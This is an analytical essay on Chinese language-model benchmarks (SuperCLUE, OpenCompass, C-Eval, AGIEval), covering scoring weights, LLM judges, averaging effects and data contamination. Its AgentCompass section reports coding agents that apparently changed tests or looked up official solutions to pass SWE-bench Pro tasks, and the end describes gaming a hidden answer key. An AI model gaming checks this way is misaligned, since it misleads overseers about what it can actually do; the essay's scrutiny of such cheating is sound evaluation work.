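By April 2024, SuperCLUE no longer graded answers by comparing them with ChatGPT's. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models*, an issue of Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations about Chinese AI, describes an edition with 32 models and 2,194 questions, in which GPT-4 Turbo and three other models rated each answer from 1 to 5. This removed the dependence on one opponent, and using several judges makes the result less sensitive to any one judge's bias. GPT-4 Turbo led Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3 by more than four points, so the leading model was also a judge, as in 2023.

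SuperCLUE's makers compared their 2024 results with those of Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) and reported a very high correlation. They also manually reviewed the judges' ratings on 100 randomly chosen questions and reported an average reliability of 93.80%. This review comes closer to checking individual answers than the 2023 correlation did. But the figure depends heavily on what counted as agreement, since a judge's 4 and a person's 5 could count as a match or a mistake. With 100 questions, the sampling error for one judge would also be about five percentage points either way.

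The 2026 editions have a different emphasis. In the March edition, ByteDance's Doubao Seed-2.0-pro scored 71.53, the best result for a Chinese model among 22 Chinese and foreign models, according to *2026国产AI多极引领，海外仅剩三短板* (天天值得买, 2026), a repost of a developer's blog. It was 0.95 points from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in third place. The July edition covered 12 Chinese models. *中文大模型谁最强？千问第一 DeepSeek未进前三* (快科技, 2026), from a technology news site, gives the weights behind that edition's total score.

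| Task in July 2026 | Weight, % |
|---|---|
| Agentic coding | 25 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 18 |
| Scientific reasoning | 16 |
| Following precise instructions | 16 |
| Avoiding hallucinations (invented facts) | 16 |
| Planning tasks for an agent | 9 |

In agentic coding, a model works on a programming task over many steps instead of writing one piece of code. Agentic coding replaced an older code-writing task in July. The six tasks do not include small talk, role-play or creative writing, which were separate categories in 2023. A program can usually check code, mathematics and whether a model followed many kinds of precise instructions, so judges' biases probably matter less than in 2023. Those biases could still affect the hallucination and planning scores if a model grades those tasks.

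The weights can decide which model comes first. In July, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max led with 71.48, ahead of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 with 70.68. Kimi scored 75.79 in agentic coding against Qwen's 68.42, which gave it a 1.84-point advantage in the total, so Qwen must have gained 2.64 points over Kimi on the other five tasks combined. Kimi would have come first if agentic coding had counted for more than about 32% of the total, with the other weights reduced in proportion. A software company might reasonably prefer Kimi, while someone who mainly wants reliable facts might prefer Qwen, which was far ahead in avoiding hallucinations.

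In the November edition, Qwen4-Max scored 61.61, Kimi K3.1 Pro 61.46 and Tencent's Hy4 61.01, according to 快科技's *千问、腾讯混元与Kimi并列第1 中文大模型最新榜单公布* (2026). SuperCLUE now treats models within one point of each other as tied, so the three shared first place among Chinese models. Under this rule, Qwen and Kimi would have tied in July too.

| Edition | Models | How the score was formed | Leading result |
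|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | GPT-4 compared OPEN answers with ChatGPT's | GPT-4, 94.64% |
| April 2024 | 32 | Four models rated answers from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 Turbo, over 4 points ahead of Ernie Bot 4.0 and Baichuan3 |
| July 2026 | 12, all Chinese | Weighted average of six tasks | Qwen3.8-Max, 71.48 |
| November 2026 | Chinese ranking | Total score, with a one-point margin for ties | Qwen4-Max, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Hy4, 61.0–61.6 |

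The leading score fell by almost ten points between July and November, although the models had improved. In November, Qwen4-Max scored 18.39 points more than its predecessor, a September release of Qwen3.8-Max, which therefore scored 43.22. Qwen3.8-Max had led in July with 71.48. The two releases may differ somewhat, but the 28-point drop almost certainly comes mainly from harder or different tasks. The November results also include a score for very long inputs, which was not among July's six tasks. Similarly, Doubao's 71.53 in March and Qwen's 71.48 in July don't show that the two models were equally good.

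#### How many tasks are behind the November scores

快科技 doesn't give the number of questions in the November edition, but the agentic coding percentages are exactly what 26 tasks would produce. Qwen4-Max and Hy4 both scored 57.69% (15 of 26), 15.38 points more than their previous versions (11 of 26). Those older versions had exceeded the time limit on 69.23% (18) and 26.92% (7) of the tasks. In July, the agentic coding scores of Kimi and Qwen fit 72 and 65 successes out of 95, which could mean 95 tasks or several attempts at a smaller number.

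If there were 26 tasks, each was worth 3.8 points of the coding score, and a score of 57.69% had a sampling error of about 19 points either way. If agentic coding still counted for a quarter of the total, solving one more task would have raised a model's total by 0.96 points, which is about the one-point margin for ties. A gap larger than that margin therefore wouldn't necessarily reflect a real difference in ability.

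The older Qwen model ran out of time on 18 of 26 tasks but succeeded on 11. If both figures cover the same tasks, at least three unfinished runs must have earned credit, so the scoring rule for timeouts matters, particularly for slow models. The two new models finished every task. Qwen4-Max also cost about 1.90 yuan per question, 87% less than the version before it.

The gains in other tasks were even larger. Qwen4-Max scored 73.61 on avoiding hallucinations, up 40.56 points, and 77.80 on very long inputs, up 33.42. Hy4 had the highest scores among Chinese models on very long inputs (88.86) and on following precise instructions (50.00). A buyer who needs a model for long documents would learn more from the 11-point gap between Hy4 and Qwen4-Max on that task than from the three-way tie in total scores.

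### Who runs SuperCLUE and what outsiders can check

SuperCLUE grew out of CLUE, the group behind the older Chinese language tests of the same name. Ding describes its makers as a team of university researchers, many from Westlake University in Hangzhou. On the 2023 paper, three of the ten authors listed Westlake as their affiliation and the other seven listed CLUE. The group's GitHub account, CLUEbenchmark, also lists its more specialised tests: SuperCLUE-Safety, which uses hostile multi-turn conversations; SuperCLUE-Agent; and SuperCLUE-Auto, which tests knowledge for the car industry. Their results are separate from the general ranking, so a claim to be "first on SuperCLUE" should name the test and the date.

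In 2023, Xu and colleagues planned to train their own judging model and offer evaluation services. If the group sells these services to developers it ranks, it would have a commercial interest in keeping them satisfied. This wouldn't show that any ranking was biased, but readers would need to know who had paid for what. Lei Jing considers third-party tests such as SuperCLUE more neutral than tests made by model developers. But according to the article, the organisations behind these tests choose their own weights and scoring rules, with limited transparency.

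Users asked for more detail about SuperCLUE's evaluation in its first year. In November 2023, a user of CLUEbenchmark's SuperCLUE repository asked how to get from the numbers in the paper to those on the leaderboard. In January 2024, another asked for sample code for running the automatic evaluation on a model. A third asked what "logic and reasoning" covered, citing a question about whether a comedian who could read newspapers at two could read books at three. As of October 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed the repository's last change as May 2024. Unless the group has updated them since, the code and documents there don't show how the 2026 editions work.

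Keeping the questions private protects a test from contamination and makes it harder to prepare a model for the test's particular wording. Replacing questions between editions gives similar protection for a while, even if the old ones are public. Neither method protects a test completely, because testing a commercial model over the internet requires sending the questions to its developer's servers, where the developer could keep them.

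The drawback is that outsiders can't check the questions, the grading or the verdicts. Researchers can inspect every MMLU question and find mistakes in the answer key. C-Eval withholds only the answers, which works because each question has one correct letter. This would work less well for open-ended questions, since anyone who has the questions can train a model to write the kind of answer that a judge prefers.

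A test maker can keep its questions private and still publish the number of questions per task, the judge's name and instructions, the rule for timeouts and the results of human checks, none of which would help a developer cheat. It could also publish each model's result on every question, identified only by number, so that others could calculate the sampling error of the differences between models and see how much the ranking depends on the weights.

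## How OpenCompass runs tests and builds its leaderboards

Anyone can use Shanghai AI Laboratory's free OpenCompass software to run C-Eval or MMLU on a model and report an "OpenCompass score". This differs from a place on an OpenCompass leaderboard, for which the laboratory chooses the tests, the settings and often the judge, and combines the results into one number.

### From a configuration file to a results table

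*OpenCompass*, the 2026 paper by Cao and colleagues, describes a run in four stages: configuration, inference, evaluation and summary. The user lists the models and datasets in a Python file or on the command line. Each dataset's settings determine how the software loads the questions, builds the prompt and scores the replies, and how many solved examples it includes. According to OpenCompass' *FAQ*, users can also write examples directly into the prompt template. The settings then still name a component called ZeroRetriever, so the test can look zero-shot when it isn't.

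The software pairs every model with every dataset, so three models and four datasets give 12 pairs. A partitioner splits this work into tasks that can run independently, and a runner sends the tasks to the available processors, tracks them and retries any that fail. On a machine with eight graphics processors, tasks that need four each run two at a time. Splitting the work into more tasks adds loading time, because each task loads the model again. The way the work is split and scheduled affects how long a test takes but shouldn't affect the score.

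OpenCompass runs inference and evaluation as separate stages. It saves the model's replies to files and scores them afterwards, so a tester can apply a new extraction rule to old replies without running the model again.

The last stage produces a table of results. According to OpenCompass' *Results Summary*, each dataset has a version code calculated from the evaluation method, the prompt, the output length limit and other settings. If two MMLU scores have different codes, the tests differed in some way. Publishing the codes with the scores would clear up confusion like that over LLaMA-65B's MMLU score in 2023, but people rarely do this.

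OpenCompass scores a group of datasets by taking the unweighted average of its members' scores, unless the user sets weights. For MMLU, this produces a macro average instead of the original micro average. If one member's score is missing, the software gives no group score.

Cao and colleagues listed tests with images and multi-turn conversations as future work. OpenCompass added multi-turn inference in July 2026 and tests that combine text and images in August.

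### Scoring by perplexity

OpenCompass usually scores base models on multiple-choice questions by perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)]

The software adds each option to the question, calculates the perplexity of each text and takes the option with the lowest perplexity as the model's answer. Suppose the question about the list from 25 to 100 is 20 tokens long and its log-probabilities add up to −40. If the model gives "76" a probability of 0.2, the perplexity of the whole text is exp(41.61/21), or about 7.25. If it gives "75" a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is about 7.50, so the software chooses "76" over "75".

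Because the formula divides by the length of the whole text, it can favour long options. A wrong option of three tokens with a total probability of 0.1 would have a perplexity of about 6.3 and be chosen over "76", although the model assigns it only half the probability. The early version of lm-evaluation-harness tended to favour short options. The bias disappears if the software attaches only the answer letters, which are equally long.

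The original MMLU code compares only the probabilities of the four answer letters, which takes one pass through the model instead of four. OpenCompass rarely uses this method because a space before or after a letter can change how the tokenizer splits the text, which makes results unreliable.

Chat models always write a reply, mainly because many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity. Base models also write replies when a question has no options or when the tester wants them to show their reasoning.

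### Rules, judges and the cascade

OpenCompass usually scores MMLU and C-Eval by plain accuracy, using a rule-based evaluator, according to its *Metric Calculation*. Another rule-based evaluator parses mathematical formulas, so it could accept 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2. AGIEval's exact match might reject that answer.

When OpenCompass uses an LLM judge, it sends the judge the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, and asks whether the reply is correct. OpenCompass' *LLM as Judge Evaluation* recommends this for replies that give an answer without its option letter, such as "there are 76 numbers". For open-ended tasks such as creative writing, the judge instead compares the reply with one from a leading commercial model.

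The cascade evaluator, which OpenCompass introduced in April 2025, combines the two methods. The rules go first, and only the replies they mark wrong go to the judge. In an example from the documentation, the rules accept 70 of 100 replies and the judge accepts 15 of the remaining 30, so the final accuracy is 85%. If the rules accept a share r and the judge accepts a share q of the rest, then

final accuracy = r + (1 − r)q

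The second term can't be negative, so adding the judge can raise a score but never lower it. This correction is right if the rules' only error is missing correct answers. But the rules can also accept wrong answers by extracting the wrong letter, and those replies never go to the judge.

The judge can make mistakes in the same direction. Suppose 12 of the 30 replies that the rules rejected in the example were correct and 18 were wrong. A judge that accepted 11 of the 12 and four of the 18 would also produce a score of 85%, although the true accuracy was 82%. A lenient judge raises weak models' scores more, because more of their replies reach it. If it accepts one wrong reply in ten, a model with a true accuracy of 60% gains four points and a model with 90% gains one.

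OpenCompass also has a parallel mode, in which the rules and the judge both check every reply and either can accept it. The documentation describes this mode as potentially more lenient. It is more lenient than either method alone, but it accepts the same replies as the other mode if the judge's verdicts are consistent. The parallel mode requires more judge calls, but it also shows how often the judge rejects a reply that the rules accepted.

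The laboratory trains its own judge models. *CompassJudger-1* (Cao, Lam and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for open-ended answers. The academic leaderboard uses another, CompassVerifier-32B, to check replies against reference answers. Outsiders can run CompassVerifier-32B themselves by following the *Model Evaluation Guide* for LMDeploy, a tool that serves models.

### What the leaderboards have covered

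C-Eval, AGIEval and MMLU were prominent in OpenCompass's early dataset list. EvalScope, which can run tests through OpenCompass, reproduces a version of the list that groups all three with CMMLU, GAOKAO-Bench and other school, university and professional exams. The list covered what the software could run, so it doesn't establish that the 2023 leaderboard averaged all three.

At the end of 2023, OpenCompass announced an annual leaderboard and promised a "comprehensive, objective, and neutral reference". The leaderboard would cover language, knowledge, reasoning, creative work, long texts and agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks). In January 2024, OpenCompass 2.0 split the project into CompassKit (the software), CompassHub (a directory of benchmarks) and CompassRank (the rankings).

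#### CompassBench

CompassBench was the laboratory's own test, with largely private questions. OpenCompass' *CompassBench 介绍* ("Introduction to CompassBench") sets out the rules for the August 2024 edition, which covered seven abilities. Tasks in knowledge, mathematics and tool use had objective answers. An LLM judge assessed tasks in language, everyday reasoning and instruction following. Coding had both kinds of task.

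On the objective questions, models received no solved examples and had to reason before answering. If the software couldn't extract an answer because the model had ignored the required format, the answer counted as wrong. The score therefore partly measured the ability to follow instructions, as in INCLUDE-2.0. OpenCompass published sample questions so that developers could see what to expect, but the actual test used different mathematics and agent questions.

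For the judged questions, the judge compared each reply with a reference reply and chose one of five verdicts: much better, slightly better, equal, slightly worse or much worse. It received a checklist for each question, had to write its analysis before its verdict, and was told to declare ties sparingly. Frequent ties make models hard to separate, as happened with the user votes in the 2023 edition of SuperCLUE. The five verdicts can distinguish a model that loses most comparisons narrowly from one that loses them badly, but only if the final score gives the two kinds of loss different values.

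#### The academic leaderboard

The academic leaderboard uses public datasets, so outsiders can repeat its tests. Around early 2025, OpenCompass' *CompassAcademic Leaderboard* averaged eight:

- MMLU-Pro and GPQA diamond, for knowledge and reasoning
- BBH, for logical reasoning
- MATH-500 and AIME, for mathematics
- LiveCodeBench and HumanEval, for programming
- IFEval, for following instructions that a program can check

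By the time of the 2026 paper, BBH, MATH-500 and HumanEval had been dropped. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very hard questions written by specialists, had been added to the other five.

According to OpenCompass' *Guide to Reproducing CompassAcademic Leaderboard Results*, the laboratory usually updates the leaderboard every two weeks. It removes datasets on which models score close to the maximum, and models more than about six months to a year old. It also publishes the current settings and updates existing results when the settings change. These rules are sensible for comparing current models, but they mean that an average of 75 in two successive years doesn't show whether models have improved.

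The 2026 average includes neither C-Eval nor AGIEval, and all six of its tests are in English. A high rank on this Chinese laboratory's academic leaderboard is therefore not direct evidence that a model is good at Chinese or knows about China.

### How an unweighted average weights the tests

The average in the 2026 table weights the six tests equally. For Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, the leader at the time, this is (92.79 + 37.98 + 91.54 + 93.44 + 89.31 + 82.86)/6 = 81.32. However, a test with widely spread scores affects the ranking more than one on which all models score similarly, and it can outweigh several other tests.

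The standard deviations below use the scores of all 52 models that Cao and colleagues list. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest scores among the ten models with the best averages.

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score | Standard deviation | Gap within the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 15.21 | 96.04 | 20.3 | 7.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 30.76 | 86.19 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
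| GPQA diamond | 46.34 | 91.54 | 10.0 | 8.8 |
| HLE | 3.81 | 37.98 | 8.0 | 16.9 |
| IFEval | 60.26 | 94.64 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 63.03 | 89.31 | 5.3 | 5.9 |

A model that scores one standard deviation higher than another on AIME gains 3.4 points in the average. The same lead on MMLU-Pro adds 0.9 points, so across the whole table AIME has nearly four times as much influence on the average.

This can decide the order of two models. MiniCPM-Sala has an average of 58.68 and Kimi-K2-Instruct has 57.04.

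| Test | MiniCPM-Sala | Kimi-K2-Instruct | MiniCPM-Sala's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 81.04 | 49.06 | 31.98 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 54.67 | 46.76 | 7.91 |
| HLE | 9.29 | 6.73 | 2.56 |
| MMLU-Pro | 71.99 | 78.39 | −6.40 |
| IFEval | 76.89 | 88.54 | −11.65 |
| GPQA diamond | 58.21 | 72.73 | −14.52 |

Without AIME, Kimi's average would be 58.6 and MiniCPM's 54.2. Kimi would also come out ahead if each lead were divided by the test's standard deviation before averaging, a common way to give tests equal influence. But the standard deviations depend on which models are in the table, so adding or removing a weak model could reverse the order of two others whose scores hadn't changed.

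HLE affects the order of the top models more than AIME does. Nine of the ten leading models scored between 91% and 97% on AIME, while their HLE scores ranged from 21% to 38%. Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's average is 2.34 points above second-placed GLM-5's, and HLE accounts for 1.64 of those points. GLM-5 scored higher on AIME, LiveCodeBench and IFEval.

AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems. The AIME scores OpenCompass published in early 2025 were multiples of 1/30, which is consistent with one attempt at each problem. DeepSeek's distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters both scored 60.00, or 18 of 30. The AIME scores in the 2026 table are multiples of 1/960, which suggests 32 attempts at each problem. Averaging repeated attempts removes most of the luck in individual attempts, but a different set of 30 problems could still favor different models.

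Solving one AIME problem every time adds 0.56 points to a model's average. The models from 11th to 15th place are within 0.17 points of each other, so their order means very little. The gap between second and fifth place is 0.76 points, which is less than a model gains from solving two AIME problems every time.

### GPT-5-mini's MMLU-Pro score

GPT-5-mini, one of the models in that close group, has an MMLU-Pro score that looks wrong. It got 70.24%, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same OpenAI series, got 75.02%. GPT-5-mini did better than GPT-5-nano on the other five tests, including by 14.9 points on GPQA and 10.5 on HLE. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so sampling error can't explain GPT-5-nano's lead of almost five points.

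Comparison with other models also suggests that GPT-5-mini's 70.24% on MMLU-Pro is too low. Kimi-K2-Thinking, Mimo-V2-Flash and o3 scored within a point of GPT-5-mini on GPQA, but got between 83.0% and 84.3% on MMLU-Pro. If GPT-5-mini's true score were 83%, its average would rise from 73.15 to 75.28, moving it from 15th to 10th place.

A scoring or technical fault is the most likely explanation. Losing about 15% of the answers would lower a score of 83% to 70%, and this could happen if requests to OpenAI's servers failed or the model reached the output limit before answering. GPT-5-nano's result makes a fault that affected all models equally unlikely. Cao and colleagues don't comment on the score, and confirming the cause would require the model's replies. A real weakness in the model is also possible, but it would have to lower the MMLU-Pro score without lowering the score on GPQA, which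 also tests scientific knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-300B has an odd result in the other direction. It scores 82.95% on GPQA, slightly higher than o3, but has the lowest HLE score of all 52 models. An average hides such anomalies, so it's worth checking the individual columns before relying on a model's rank.

### AgentCompass

The laboratory's newest evaluation software, *AgentCompass* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), tests agents. The paper appeared in July 2026, and OpenCompass announced the software's release in September. By then it supported more than 30 benchmarks covering tool use, web research, scientific reasoning, coding and office productivity tasks.

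AgentCompass separates the benchmark, the environment and the agent harness. The benchmark supplies and scores the tasks, the agent's commands run in the environment, and the agent harness is the program that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, managing its steps and passing results back to it. Chen and colleagues call this program the "harness", but "agent harness" is clearer because in exam testing a harness also scores the answers.

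Chen and colleagues tested the same models on the same tasks with two agent harnesses, Mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. The tasks were real software problems, where a model writes a fix and automatic tests check it. On SWE-bench Multilingual, DeepSeek-V4-pro led Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview 72.4% to 44.0% with Mini-SWE-agent, but trailed it 61.8% to 63.0% with OpenHands. Each score was the average of three runs. The agent harness therefore matters at least as much here as the extraction rule does in an exam.

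Chen and colleagues also compared their results with scores from model developers and official leaderboards. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points lower than its published result on DeepSearchQA, a web research test, while GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points higher than its published result on SWE-bench Pro with OpenHands. Where two published scores existed, they used the one closer to their own, so some gaps would be larger if measured against the other score.

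A high score can also come from cheating. Chen and colleagues searched the records of solved SWE-bench Pro tasks for suspicious behaviour, such as changing the tests or looking up the official solution. The last column below shows what the Mini-SWE-agent scores would be if none of the suspected solutions counted.

| Model | Score with OpenHands, % | Score with Mini-SWE-agent, % | Suspected share of solved tasks, % | Score without suspected solutions, % |
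|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 9.7 | 59.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61.3 | 58.1 | 17.2 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2 | 52.9 | 17.0 | 43.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 41.8 | 50.0 | 0.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.0 | 43.6 | 3.1 | 42.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 45.7 | 39.3 | 19.0 | 31.8 |

GLM-5.2 would fall from first to fourth place, and Claude would lead by ten points. The adjustment is probably too harsh, because the researchers counted any suspicious action, even if the solution didn't depend on it, and an agent that looked up an answer might have solved the task anyway. But GLM-5.2's share is so large that its 12.6-point lead over Claude is hard to attribute to better programming ability.

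### The laboratory's own models

Shanghai AI Laboratory also develops language models, including the InternLM and Intern-S1 series. In January 2024, shortly after the promise of a neutral leaderboard, OpenCompass announced support for InternLM2 and praised the model's "extremely strong performance". The connection continues, as Chen and colleagues say that AgentCompass has served as the evaluation software for the Intern-S agents.

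None of the 52 models in the 2026 academic table is from the laboratory, so the table can't directly favour the laboratory's own models. Favouritism could also be indirect and unintended, because researchers who use the same tests to improve their own models and rank others will tend to have models that do well on those tests. They also decide when to add or drop a test. A judge model from the same laboratory could also show self-preference, although this matters less when the judge only compares a reply with a known answer.

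The academic leaderboard is easier to check for such effects than CompassBench, because its questions, settings and judge are all available. Outsiders can rerun a model with the same settings, or replace CompassVerifier-32B with another judge and see whether the ranking changes.

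## Full marks, leaked questions and wrong answer keys

OpenCompass drops datasets from its academic leaderboard once models score close to the maximum, which is called saturation. The strongest models have saturated MMLU and C-Eval but still have some room to improve on AGIEval. A high score may not mean that a model has learned the material, because some test questions have leaked into training data and some answer keys are wrong. The last few points of an exam score are therefore the least trustworthy.

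### How the scores rose

| Benchmark | Best score at release | High score in 2025 | High score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-3, 43.9% | Claude Opus 4 (chat), 92.9% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, 90.1% |
| C-Eval | GPT-4, 66.4% | Kimi-K2-Base, 92.5% | Kimi K2.5 (chat), 94.0% |
| AGIEval | GPT-4, 58.4% | Kimi-K2-Base, 84.2% | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, 84.4% |

The scores published with C-Eval and AGIEval come from prompts without examples, and on AGIEval GPT-4 reasoned before answering. Later testers used other prompts and evaluation harnesses, so only large changes in score are informative.

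Most of the rise in MMLU scores came early. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and scores rose only about six points over the next two years. For the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared seven chat models, which scored between 87.0% and 92.9%. Four scored above 89.8%, Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate for experts.

On AGIEval, the best base models still score below 91, the average that Zhong and colleagues give for top human candidates. Small differences in score also depend on the prompt. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), published in June, DeepSeek tested its base models without examples, and V4-Pro scored 83.1%. In September, for *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it tested V4-Pro again with three to five examples, and the score was 84.4%. The new V4.1-Flash scored 83.4%, a point below V4-Pro under the same prompt, though slightly above V4-Pro's June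 score.

Whether a test is saturated also depends on which models take it. Moonshot's 2025 comparison of base models includes Chinese SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions without answer options.

| Test | Kimi K2, % | DeepSeek-V3, % | Llama 4 Maverick, % | Qwen2.5-72B, % | Range, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 87.8 | 87.1 | 84.9 | 86.1 | 2.9 |
| C-Eval | 92.5 | 90.0 | 80.9 | 90.9 | 11.6 |
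| AGIEval | 84.2 | 81.6 | 67.6 | 76.9 | 16.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 69.2 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 8.6 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 77.6 | 72.1 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 27.0 |

Most of the spread in C-Eval scores comes from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, the only model here from outside China. The other three are within 2.5 points of one another. Smaller chat models follow the same pattern. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, reports C-Eval scores of 76.2% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, 82.2% for GPT-5-mini, and between 90.2% and 92.1% for four Qwen models. On a corrected version of MMLU, all six score between 91.0% and 94.0%. So C-Eval can still identify a model that is weak on Chinese exam material, but it hardly separates the Chinese models it was built to compare.

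### Which laboratories still publish exam scores

DeepSeek's June report gives MMLU, MMLU-Pro, C-Eval and AGIEval scores for base models. The September report leaves out MMLU but keeps the other three.

Alibaba's Qwen team has moved away from these exams when presenting chat models. Its model card for Qwen3.5, a 2026 model, includes C-Eval and MMLU-Pro scores, but its August 2026 card for Qwen3.8-Max has no scores for C-Eval, MMLU-Pro, MMLU or AGIEval. Moonshot published C-Eval, MMLU and AGIEval scores for Kimi K2's base model in 2025, but the model card for K3, its 2026 successor, lists none of them. The Qwen3.8-Max and K3 cards are mostly about coding and agent tasks.

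Exams remain useful during development, because a base model can't yet carry out an agent task but can choose between four options. For *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), the Qwen team trained three fairly small models that differed in how they process earlier text. They scored between 62.7% and 66.3% on MMLU, far below full marks. Two of the designs nearly tied on MMLU, at 66.30% and 66.26%, but scored 40.7% and 42.8% on MMLU-Pro. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a two-point gap over some 12,000 questions, but the team trained each design only once, so the gap could still come from chance variation between training runs.

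DeepSeek treats base models as equal if their scores are within 0.3 points. That threshold is too small for these exams. At 93% accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.5 points on C-Eval's full test and 1.4 on its validation questions. The margin for the difference between two models' scores can be somewhat smaller.

Models with similar exam scores can also differ greatly in knowledge. DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash's world knowledge as comparable to V4-Pro's. That fits their exam results, since the two base models are within a point of each other on AGIEval, C-Eval and MMLU-Pro. But it doesn't fit how many facts each model can recall unprompted. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks short factual questions in English without answer options, V4-Pro scored 55.2% and V4.1-Flash 42.3%.

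### How researchers look for leaked questions

Contamination is easiest to check when the training data are public, because researchers can search them for the text of each question. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) defines the level of contamination as the percentage of a benchmark that appears in the training data, and treats models with secret training data as a separate problem.

A text search for leaked questions finds only close copies. For the MMLU question about how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, a search would find a web page with the same wording but miss one that asks for "the count of integers from 25 to 100 inclusive", or a Chinese translation. A search can also overstate leakage, because a page may have the question without the answer.

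*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, for benchmark questions. It studied more than 15 models and six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and C-Eval. Between 1% and 45.8% of the examples appeared in the archive word for word, depending on the benchmark. The overlap grew quickly between December 2020 and October 2023, so questions that were absent from the archive when a test was released may appear there later.

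Li and colleagues also tested whether the overlap raised scores. It came with a 14% gain in accuracy on C-Eval but very little gain on MMLU. Larger models tended to benefit more, perhaps because they memorise more. Memorisation may not explain all of the C-Eval gain, since questions that many websites copy may be more standard and therefore easier. A cleaner experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with the leaked pages and one without.

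Common Crawl also only approximates a particular developer's training data. The developer may have filtered out the page with the question, or bought exam papers that were never in the archive.

#### Guessing a hidden option

Researchers can test whether a closed model has seen a question by hiding one of the wrong options and asking the model to fill it in. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but usually cannot know which wrong ones the examiner chose. In the question about the list, one wrong option is 23. A model that has never seen the question would have little reason to propose 23, so an exact match would suggest that it had seen the question.

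Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, found that ChatGPT guessed the hidden MMLU option exactly in 52% of cases and GPT-4 in 57%. These rates are hard to explain without some exposure to the questions. But some wrong options are predictable, so the rates don't mean that the models had memorised half of MMLU. If the hidden option in the list question were 75, a model could guess it by making the obvious subtraction error. Comparing the rates with those for newly written questions of the same kind would show how much predictability contributes.

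Li and colleagues, however, found that overlap hardly raised MMLU scores. Both results can be true if models had seen many of the questions but would have answered most of them correctly anyway. A model may also have seen a question without remembering the letter of the correct answer.

#### Writing fresh questions

Testers can also compare scores on an old exam with scores on new questions. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-CF* for this purpose, with 10,000 public validation questions and 10,000 private test questions. They reworded the questions they collected, shuffled the answer options and replaced some, so that models couldn't rely on memorised versions. GPT-4o scored 71.9% on the private test with no examples in the prompt and 73.4% with five, compared with about 88% on MMLU.

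Contamination accounts for at most the gap of about 15 points, and probably less. The new questions may be harder, and replacing an option with "none of the other choices" makes a question harder even for a person who has never seen it. The split into public and private halves is more useful in the long run. If the halves were equally hard at the start and models begin to do better on the public half than on the private one, leakage is the likely reason.

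The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) collected such findings across the field. It lists 432 reports of contamination, 317 of them involving test sets. Any contamination above 0% counts, so one leaked question and a fully leaked test each add one to the total. Readers can use the collection to check whether anyone has reported a problem with a given dataset, but not to estimate how common serious contamination is.

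### Whether C-Eval's mock exams were safer

Huang and colleagues expected mock exams in PDF and Word files to be safer from leaks than the official papers that AGIEval uses. The 14% gain that Li and colleagues found within months of C-Eval's release is evidence against this. If the precaution had worked well, the search would have found few of the questions, and models would have gained little on those it did find. Some of the questions were evidently also on ordinary web pages.

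The file format offers even less protection now. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's mixed text-and-image training data came mainly from web pages and PDFs. It also trained the model to read text in images. Scanned mock exams were awkward to use in 2023, but developers can now process them routinely. The non-public questions from Weipu may have stayed out of training data longer, although a developer could have bought or licensed the same material.

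Li and colleagues did not test AGIEval, so their results can't settle whether it is more contaminated than C-Eval. The growth in scores doesn't suggest that C-Eval is less contaminated. Between GPT-4's release scores and the highest scores above, the share of wrong answers fell by 82% on C-Eval (from 33.6% to 6.0%) and by 63% on AGIEval (from 41.6% to 15.6%). If the official papers in AGIEval had leaked much more than the mock exams in C-Eval, AGIEval scores might have been expected to improve faster. But AGIEval also includes competition mathematics questions that aren't multiple choice, which would slow its progress regardless of leakage.

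On balance, avoiding the Gaokao papers was sensible, and it probably kept C-Eval's questions out of training data for longer. By 2026, however, it is no reason to trust a high C-Eval score more than a high AGIEval score.

### What a withheld answer key can't prevent

A public leaderboard like C-Eval's gives developers a reason to pursue the score itself. Keeping the test answers secret stops them from training on the official key, which is the crudest method, but they still have the questions and can produce their own key.

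GPT-4 could have supplied a set of answers in 2023. It answered 68.7% of the test questions correctly when given five examples, so a weaker model trained on its answers could have moved towards that score without learning much else. People could have produced more accurate answers. At two minutes per question, one person would need about 410 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work, to answer all 12,342. This would cost much less than training a large model, and the scoring server would have no way to detect that a model had been trained on the answers.

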